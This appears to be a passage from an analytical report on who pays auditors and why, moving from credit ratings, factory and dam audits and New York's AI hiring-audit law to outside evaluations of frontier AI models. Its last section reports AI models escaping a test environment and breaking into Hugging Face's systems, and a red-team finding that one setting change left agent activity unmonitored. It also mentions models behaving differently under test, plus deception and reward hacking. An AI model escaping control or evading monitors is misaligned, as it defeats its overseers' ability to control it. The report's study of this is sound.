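Returning to a system in which investors pay for ratings would not necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which raters working for investors tended to give companies ratings that suited their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

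### Factory audits paid for by the brand or the supplier

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, and sometimes make the supplier pay. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory at different times. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

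This is a much smaller effect than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier who paid still could not freely choose its auditor. The auditing company also had to keep the brand satisfied. But nobody repeated these audits to count the actual violations, so both kinds of audit may have missed many of them.

Payment was not the study's main subject. The brands did not choose at random who would pay, but interviews suggested that they did not base the choice on suppliers' behavior, which makes the result more credible. Other features of an audit had effects of similar size, so an independent payer doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when a member of the team had visited the factory before. All-male teams reported fewer violations than mixed or all-female ones, and teams with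 better-trained members found more.

The brands chose auditing companies very carefully, but very few tried to influence which auditors those companies sent, although they could have. This is odd if the brands wanted information. They may not have known that the individual auditors made a difference, or perhaps they mostly wanted a respected company's name.

Factory audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions, which prohibited both hazards.

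### The certified dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as safe four months earlier, according to The Brazilian Report.

Vale needed such certificates to comply with the law. Brazil had suffered earlier dam disasters and required mining companies to obtain declarations of stability from auditors, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *SEC Enforcement Division's ESG Task Force "Lifts the Vale" on Its Scrutiny*.

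In April 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Vale with misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Its complaint alleged that Vale obtained eight fraudulent declarations for the Brumadinho dam between 2016 and 2018. Vale allegedly removed auditors who refused to give it what it wanted and pressured others. One auditor allegedly promised declarations in return for lucrative contracts, provided that Vale made long-term repairs that both knew could not remove the immediate danger. The SEC also said the safety analysis used flawed data.

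Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). The case ended in March 2023 with a $55.9 million payment, according to NYU SEED, a database of securities cases. That was small compared with the drop in Vale's market value after the collapse, which was at least $4 billion.

TÜV SÜD, the certifier, has spent years in legal proceedings over the Brumadinho dam disaster. Almost 1,200 affected people took action against it in Germany. As of December 2026, the engineers who had certified the dam were due to give evidence in Munich (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). Brazilian prosecutors had also brought charges of intentional homicide, but in June 2026 a higher court was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal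 case (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*).

The certificates did not spare Vale from lawsuits, and the way it had allegedly obtained them became part of the case against it. An audit obtained this way protects the company only until someone investigates how it was obtained. Someone was bound to investigate after 270 deaths, but a court might have accepted the certificate without further inquiry after a smaller accident. The certificates may also have protected individual managers better than they protected the company.

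### A favourable result or protection from blame

Lenient audits can suit buyers who need a favourable result for a sale or permit, as well as buyers who want protection from blame. Studying blame avoidance in these industries requires separating the two motives.

The car owners are the easiest to classify. Hardly anyone will ever blame a particular driver for a child's asthma, so drivers have almost no use for evidence that they took care. They want to keep using their cars without paying for repairs. The New York study therefore shows that inspectors can become lenient even when their customers aren't seeking protection from blame.

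A bond issuer also benefits immediately from a good rating because it pays less interest. Its managers might also want a rating they could point to if the company later defaulted, but the S&P study can't detect that motive because the interest savings alone would explain the results. The Gujarat experiment can't isolate blame avoidance either. Factories needed a report to stay open and a clean one to avoid penalties, and the experiment changed the auditors' incentives without changing how much blame a factory could expect for pollution.

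Vale needed the declarations by law, and its managers could expect severe blame if the dam failed. Either would have been a reason to replace a reluctant auditor, so the case doesn't show whether Vale was trying to meet the legal requirement or avoid blame.

The supply-chain study is slightly more informative because brands and suppliers paid for the same kind of audit for different reasons. Suppliers mainly wanted orders, while brands feared for their reputations, since reporters and campaigners blame them for disasters at factories they don't own. Brands got stricter audits than suppliers did, though one might expect the opposite if the wish for cover were the main cause of lenient audits. This is only weak evidence against cover as a cause, because a brand can often leave the cost of repairs to the supplier. Like a hospital auditing a vendor's system, it therefore loses less from bad findings.

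A direct test would compare buyers who gain equally from a clean report but differ in how much blame they can expect after an accident. Frakes and Gruber similarly compared how doctors treated patients who could sue and patients who couldn't. None of these audit studies makes such a comparison. They give strong evidence that buyers can obtain lenient audits, but much less evidence about how many do so to avoid blame.

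### Investors who want someone to sue

The collapse of the accounting firm Laventhol and Horwath provided a cleaner test of one part of the motive, the insurance that Wallace described. The firm, then one of the largest in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in November 1990 after a series of lawsuits over its work. The bankruptcy did not change its clients' audited accounts, but shareholders who lost money because of an error in those accounts could no longer expect the firm to compensate them.

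In *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices* (1994), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams studied the share prices of companies audited by Laventhol & Horwath, an accounting firm that went bankrupt. Prices fell when news of the bankruptcy came out, which suggests that investors had been paying partly for the right to sue the auditor. The losses were larger for companies that had recently gone public. American law makes it easier to recover money from an auditor over newly issued shares, so the right to sue should have been worth most to those companies' investors.

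The fall could also have happened because the clients had to pay for a new auditor, or because investors began to doubt the old audits. The larger losses at newly listed companies are evidence against the cost explanation, unless changing auditors was especially costly for them. They are weaker evidence against the doubt explanation, because a young company has a short record and investors depend more on its audited accounts.

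The test also concerns money rather than blame. Menon and Williams's results support the idea that people value an audit partly for what it will do for them after a failure, but don't show that managers value it as an excuse.

This evidence also gives no reason to think that buyers who want insurance get worse audits. The demand for insurance could make audits more accurate if it leads investors to prefer auditors rich enough to be worth suing, because those auditors also have the most to lose from a careless report.

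### When reputation and liability keep auditors honest

Companies have paid their own auditors for more than a century, and many of those auditors do careful work. The usual explanation is that an auditor's business depends on people trusting its reports, so no single fee is worth the risk of losing that trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this defence of issuer-paid rating agencies, but also points to evidence that who pays affects the level of ratings.

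Financial auditing provides some of the best support for the defence. If fees corrupted auditors, they should be most lenient towards the clients who paid them most. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis tested this in *Does Size Matter?* (2000), using local offices of the five largest American accounting firms. They found that auditors treated an office's larger clients more conservatively. A scandal at a large client would have done the firm more damage and probably led to bigger lawsuits.

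An auditor's reputation also seems to matter where lawsuits are difficult. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (2008), by Joseph Weber, Michael Willenborg and Jieying Zhang, examines the scandal at ComROAD, a German technology company that invented most of its sales while KPMG was its auditor. German law largely protected auditors from shareholders' claims, yet the share prices of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3% around the main revelations, and more clients than usual left the firm. The other clients' shareholders had little hope of suing KPMG, so they were presumably worried about the quality of its audits.

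Even in Gujarat, Duflo and her co-authors found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better in markets with only a few large auditors, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight. The New York garages were stricter where they had fewer competitors, which is consistent with part of that view.

Liability and supervision have limits too. In 2010, New York's regulators carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of emissions-testing facilities, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Yet over the period that included these checks, garages with more competitors were still more lenient. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that many observers think neither reputation nor the fear of penalties is an effective deterrent for rating agencies.

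Whether reputation makes an auditor more accurate depends largely on whose opinion the auditor needs. Shareholders rely on a company's accounts, can sell their shares if they lose trust in the auditor, and eventually find out if the profits were invented. A driver in New York chooses the garage himself and has no use for an accurate emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust will never know which garage passed the car. The factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency could win an auditor more work than a reputation for accuracy.

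## Employers, online platforms and public buyers of AI

Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its electricity, but an employer that posts none has so far faced little risk of punishment. New York therefore gives some idea of how many organisations want an audit when they can easily do without one.

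### What a New York bias audit measures

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

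The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 of the men and 30 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often, so the ratio for women is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.50}=0.6$$

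If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to report ratios by age or disability.

Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination, so a ratio of 0.6 would interest a plaintiff's lawyer. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the number, so it doesn't need a lenient auditor to comply, though it might still want one because of other discrimination laws.

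### Deciding that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these things, and two employers with identical software can reach opposite answers if their recruiters defer to it to different degrees. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role.

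For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

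These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also wrote to the employers and got 26 replies, 23 of them from employers that said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply.

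Gerchick and her co-authors searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law.

### Who looks for missing audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

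In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

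The risk of getting caught may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

### What an auditor can leave out

The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but nobody licenses them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, most of whom sold audits or related services, between July and December 2023. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice, which two described as more lucrative than audits. A few employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. By contrast, American law bars a company's financial auditor from selling that company certain other services.

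Auditors also struggled to get data. Most employers lease their hiring software, and the law binds the employer but not the vendor. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Another said a client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female.

An auditor can make a tool look better by choosing the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would not do this themselves. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the employer may also exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses this.

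If there is too little real data, the auditor may use invented test data. Gerchick and colleagues found this in 16% of reports, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. If every group's scores come from the same generator, about half of each group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, so the audit cannot detect any bias in the real tool.

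Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, which affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. Suppose that *n* women are known to have applied, the tool selected *k* of them, and the employer doesn't know the sex of another *x* applicants. If all *x* were women, the true selection rate for women, *r*, would lie between two limits:

$$\frac{k}{n+x}\le r\le\frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

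In the earlier example, *n* is 100 and *k* is 30. With 50 applicants of unknown sex, the results could vary as follows.

| Treatment of the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate for women | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out of the calculation | 30% | 0.60 |
| All women, none selected | 20% | 0.40 |
| All women, all selected | 53% | 1.07 |

In the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption about the missing applicants. That assumption is extreme, since they are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminate, but an employer with a ratio of 0.9 and thousands of missing records can't be confident that its own tool doesn't discriminate.

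Some auditors and vendors were confident anyway. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any point.

### Paying for an audit and then hiding it

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers mostly publish the good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then chose not to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

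Gerchick's larger collection makes this look less complete, since 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results can be reconciled because each report contains many ratios. Wright's 13 distinct reports had about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of reports that size will contain at least one. So many employers published a figure that a plaintiff could quote, and some employers with worse figures probably published nothing.

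Wright and colleagues argue that employers hide their audit results because publishing them is legally risky. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to calculate the same statistic that a discrimination lawyer would use against them, and offers no safe harbour in return. An employer's own lawyer may therefore advise that complying with the law is riskier than breaking it.

A rough calculation shows how an employer could save money by hiding a bad ratio. An employer that breaks the law for a whole year risks a fine of up to $547,500. If the city notices one violation in 17, as in the Comptroller's sample, the expected fine is at most about $32,000. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle a federal case about software that rejected older applicants. Hiding the ratio would therefore be cheaper if publishing it raised the chance of a similar settlement by more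 than about 9 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if the city imposed less than the maximum fine, or if the employer feared a more expensive lawsuit.

In the earlier model, a bad result that an employer must publish is a negative shield, because it increases the loss from blame. An employer that expects a bad result would rather not have the audit. Employers that already have a good result can use it for protection, though a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out a lawsuit.

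The federal part of this risk may have shrunk. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on unequal results conflicts with the main federal law against job discrimination. Private lawsuits over hiring software continue, including one against the vendor Workday. If employers hid audits mainly because they feared federal regulators, they should now publish more of them, so the students' search is worth repeating.

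### Platforms that cannot opt out

The largest online platforms and search engines in the European Union have no such discretion. The European Commission decides which services are large enough, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) then requires each to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report. As in New York, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. But Groves and colleagues noted that the management consulting firms offering DSA audits were not doing New York bias audits in 2023. In New York, three specialist firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

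According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), 21 of 23 services published the required audit reports in the second round, in late 2025, all except Temu and XNXX. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

Although this seems to contradict the idea that auditors please whoever pays them, the opinions on individual obligations were much more favourable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that 79% were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and another 15% were positive with comments. The negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

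The two sets of figures are compatible if one or two failed obligations can make the overall opinion negative. With 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, a platform would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. Platforms may have improved between the two rounds, or auditors may have become more lenient. The engineers in Gujarat repeated audits to check the results, but nobody has repeated the platforms' audits to find out which explanation is right.

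A negative audit opinion may also do little harm to a platform when almost all its competitors have one, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory of herding would predict.

What the auditors checked matters more than the grades. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to society. In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process, linked each risk to a countermeasure and kept its paperwork in order, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Only X received any negative opinions on these two articles. The audit reports alone don't show whether X was worse than the other platforms or its auditor was stricter.

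Power criticised audits of this kind. A platform could pass such an audit and have an orderly file to show a court while still recommending content about self-harm to teenagers.

The reports have other limits. DSA Observatory notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) that some platforms defined the benchmarks for their own compliance and disclosed that they had done so. According to KPMG, open investigations by the Commission constrained the auditors' overall conclusions. Reports also exclude obligations that don't apply to the service, and the audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) lists dozens of these. That audit also has a separate grade for partial compliance that the company has since corrected. The grade helps readers identify current problems and gives the company a reason to fix problems before the auditor signs the report.

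### What auditors say about their clients

Neither law can show why a company would buy an audit voluntarily. The best evidence on that comes from *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), which draws on interviews with 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Eighteen of the organisations audited or advised other companies, and the rest had internal auditors.

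Of the 324 remarks about motives in the interviews, 104 concerned regulation and 69 concerned reputation, the two most common themes. Many of the auditors were talking about laws that did not yet exist, especially the EU's AI Act. One auditor in Singapore said that companies "don't want to get in trouble with either the media or the regulators". He added that clients soon realised they didn't want to use a bad model anyway.

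These are counts of remarks, so an auditor who talks a lot about regulation adds more to the total. Neither theme amounts to blame avoidance, since a wish to comply or to win customers would explain the same remarks. The clearest cases of blame avoidance were clients who sought audits after a public outcry, as Facebook did with its civil rights audit.

The auditors wrote their reports almost entirely for readers inside the client company. A private report can't reassure the public, but an executive can show it to her board, or to a court if something goes wrong. But a company that only wanted to learn would also keep the report private. Many auditors had no measure of an audit's success, and some found the question of how to measure it new and interesting. That seems odd if their clients were paying mainly for information, although consultants in other fields may be no better at measuring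 success.

Other remarks suggest that clients did want to learn. One auditor was pleased to tell a client that removing 20 variables from a model had greatly reduced its unequal effects. In New York, an auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results suggested a problem. A buyer who wanted only a clean certificate would have restricted access at that point.

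Companies may want different things from the same auditor. Kazim, of Holistic AI, told Tech Monitor that some companies want light guidance or a "reputational boost", while others want a forensic examination of their data and algorithms. He did not say how many want each.

All of this evidence is second-hand. Auditors have a commercial interest in describing their clients as sincere, and a client who wants protection from blame has no reason to tell the auditor. Researchers could ask the buyers directly, as Artinger and his co-authors asked German managers about their defensive decisions.

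### Certificates that buyers may not check

An organisation that buys AI often has to rely on documents from the vendor. According to IFOW, a British research institute on work, the UK recruitment industry's trade body and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, recommended that recruiters ask vendors for audit documents before using their tools. Recruiters can ask in a single email, but most lack the data and expertise to check the answer.

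A buyer may learn little from a vendor's document. In New York, for example, the rules let employers that use the same hiring tool pool their data for the audit. Gerchick and colleagues think audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling can be sensible, since a small employer may not have enough applicants for a reliable test. But employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups equally across the pool may not do so at a particular employer. Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own hiring the audit covers, and it may cover none.

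Public agencies may be even less able to check certificates. DiNapoli's staff found no inventory of AI systems, limited training and inadequate safeguards at four New York State agencies, including those responsible for prisons and driving licences, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Agencies that don't know which AI systems they have are unlikely to have checked the certificates for them. New York City does keep a list, but it relies on its agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

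The little evidence from New York contradicts what the comparison with defensive medicine suggested, that public buyers would order too many tests. However, it concerns record-keeping rather than purchases of audits, and one state may not be typical. A procurement officer reading a vendor's self-report has to judge whether it is disclosure or marketing, a difficulty captured in the title of *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a 2026 analysis of such reports for vetting public-sector AI. To learn whether buyers check vendors' claims, researchers would need procurement files that show who read a certificate, what they asked the vendor and whether the vendor ever lost the contract because of an answer.

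### Do these buyers want cover?

The tests of motive give mixed results for New York's employers. If employers were shopping for lenient auditors, we would expect some to switch after a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors and found that in nearly every case the same auditor had produced both. But they found no successor for the other 12 reports from 2023. An employer that disliked its first audit may have stopped publishing instead of looking for a new auditor.

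Buyers' choice of auditor is weak evidence of their motives here. A few firms dominate, as herding theory predicts, but nobody has published accuracy figures that would show whether buyers are passing over better auditors.

Willingness to publish is better evidence of a buyer's motives, because the law requires publication, which a buyer seeking protection from blame would avoid. The clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it fit that description. They were not trying to inform job applicants, but they may have wanted protection or may have meant to comply until they saw the results.

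Some employers also avoided AI hiring tools altogether without waiting for an audit, even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, much as a surgeon might turn away a frail patient. This may or may not help applicants, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law makes employers publish the recruiters' ratios.

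The low take-up suggests that fear of blame doesn't always lead organisations to buy audits. Employers have good reason to fear discrimination claims, yet few posted the audit the law required. Some don't use the software and others don't know about the law. For the rest, the audit is probably poor protection against blame, because it produces a public number that can be used against them. A document describing good procedures, like much of a DSA audit, would be safer for them.

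An employer can also protect itself more cheaply by keeping a human manager in charge of hiring decisions. The law then doesn't cover its software, so it needs no audit, and the company can point to the manager if an applicant sues. The manager may follow the software's ranking nearly every time, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

As a precaution, one employer in Wright's study posted a bias audit of its tool with a long disclaimer saying that, in the employer's opinion, the law did not apply to the tool.

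## Frontier AI companies: who evaluates them, who pays and what follows

Frontier developers have invited outsiders to test their models for years, mostly without a legal requirement. OpenAI, for example, has given evaluators early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Legal compliance explains little of this testing, so frontier evaluations are a better place to look for the other motives than New York, where the law required employers to buy audits and few posted one.

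The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote that outside assessments can help to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the companies' expertise. It did not mention blame, but a company seeking to avoid blame would probably give the same reasons.

### How an evaluator gets in

Frontier AI developers decide whether to invite outside evaluators. In their published safety policies, they usually promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible", phrases that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evaluators don't need an invitation to test models that anyone can download. In 2025, METR evaluated two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. However, in *Our current approach to assessing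 risks of loss of control*, METR lists its evaluations of recent Claude and GPT models as partnerships.

Evaluators invited by a company usually work from outside it, sending tasks over the internet to a checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in its training) and studying the responses. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the evaluators of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release. Such tests reveal little about how the company uses the model internally, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, raises both problems in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

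In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, which then went unmonitored. In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

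Before an evaluation begins, evaluators commonly sign non-disclosure agreements, and developers can ask them to remove sensitive material from their reports. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause would let developers select favorable reports, as in the selection of credit ratings that Skreta and Veldkamp studied. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of two evaluators has an independent 60% chance of finding it. A developer that hires one of them gets a clean report 40% of the time. If it hires both and can cancel any engagement that goes badly, it gets at least one clean report 64% of the time.

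Companies may also control which facts an evaluator can make public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Developers may also mention outside tests in their own publications. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it does so "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

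Some evaluators take money from the developers they examine and others refuse it, but even those who refuse it depend on developers for access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the broader point that because developers hold the data, logs and models, they largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. A developer that dislikes an unpaid evaluator's report can still invite someone else next time. Under the reform in Gujarat, factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. When a foundation funds an AI evaluator, the developer no longer pays but still chooses who evaluates it.

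### Six weeks at OpenAI

Before starting work at OpenAI, the non-profit research lab Transluce set out detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026. Its staff were to spend six weeks at the company from early December, examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended).

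The agreement gives them access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets them read the reasoning the models write before answering. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

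Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

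Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will receive the full version.

The second restriction is significant because the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests would miss similar behaviour in its newest internal model, the public would not learn this from the report. OpenAI has an innocent reason for the rule, since details of an unreleased model could help competitors.

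The agreement is mixed evidence of OpenAI's motives under the tests described earlier. OpenAI accepted publication before anyone knew the results, and let Transluce complain publicly about missing access. It also agreed that its own oversight committee would get any bad news in full, which would make it hard for members to claim later that they hadn't been told. A company that wanted only protection from blame would avoid creating such a record. But OpenAI makes the final decision on access, and a narrow enough set of models and tests could make a bad result unlikely.

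Three days after Transluce's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named three more assessors: Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which may still want to buy it.

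The table compares four of these engagements.

| Engagement | Time inside | Subject | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days | The models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Investigators could not query the model involved |
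| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | No publication of results about internal models |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine human control | Restricted use of what employees say |

### Who appears in the system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 such cards to the evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The average card therefore cited about seven evaluations, roughly two of them by outsiders.

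The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help assess them. A small group of foundations, companies and governments appears repeatedly among the funders, and funding is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The 68% is not evidence of bad faith, because developers need to test a model repeatedly while they build it, and their own staff can do this more quickly than outside evaluators. A count of evaluations also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as months of investigation. A more serious limitation is that the cards include only the outside findings that the developer chose to cite. If a developer commissioned a test, disliked the result and left it out, neither the test nor its funding would appear in the mapping.

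Readers may also learn little from the results that do appear. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results meant that a model was safe, even though those results often looked like signs of dangerous ability. If the public can't tell what a result means, a developer gets much of the benefit of testing regardless of what the test found.

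An evaluator that works for several developers risks less by offending one of them. But depending on a few foundations has drawbacks too. In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Whether or not the attacks were fair, an evaluator is less useful to a developer that wants to convince everyone if much of the audience distrusts it.

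The independence of government evaluators is also in question. Officials at a US government AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting concerns.

### What companies did with the findings

What developers did with outsiders' findings is some of the best evidence on why they allow evaluations. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues documented this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

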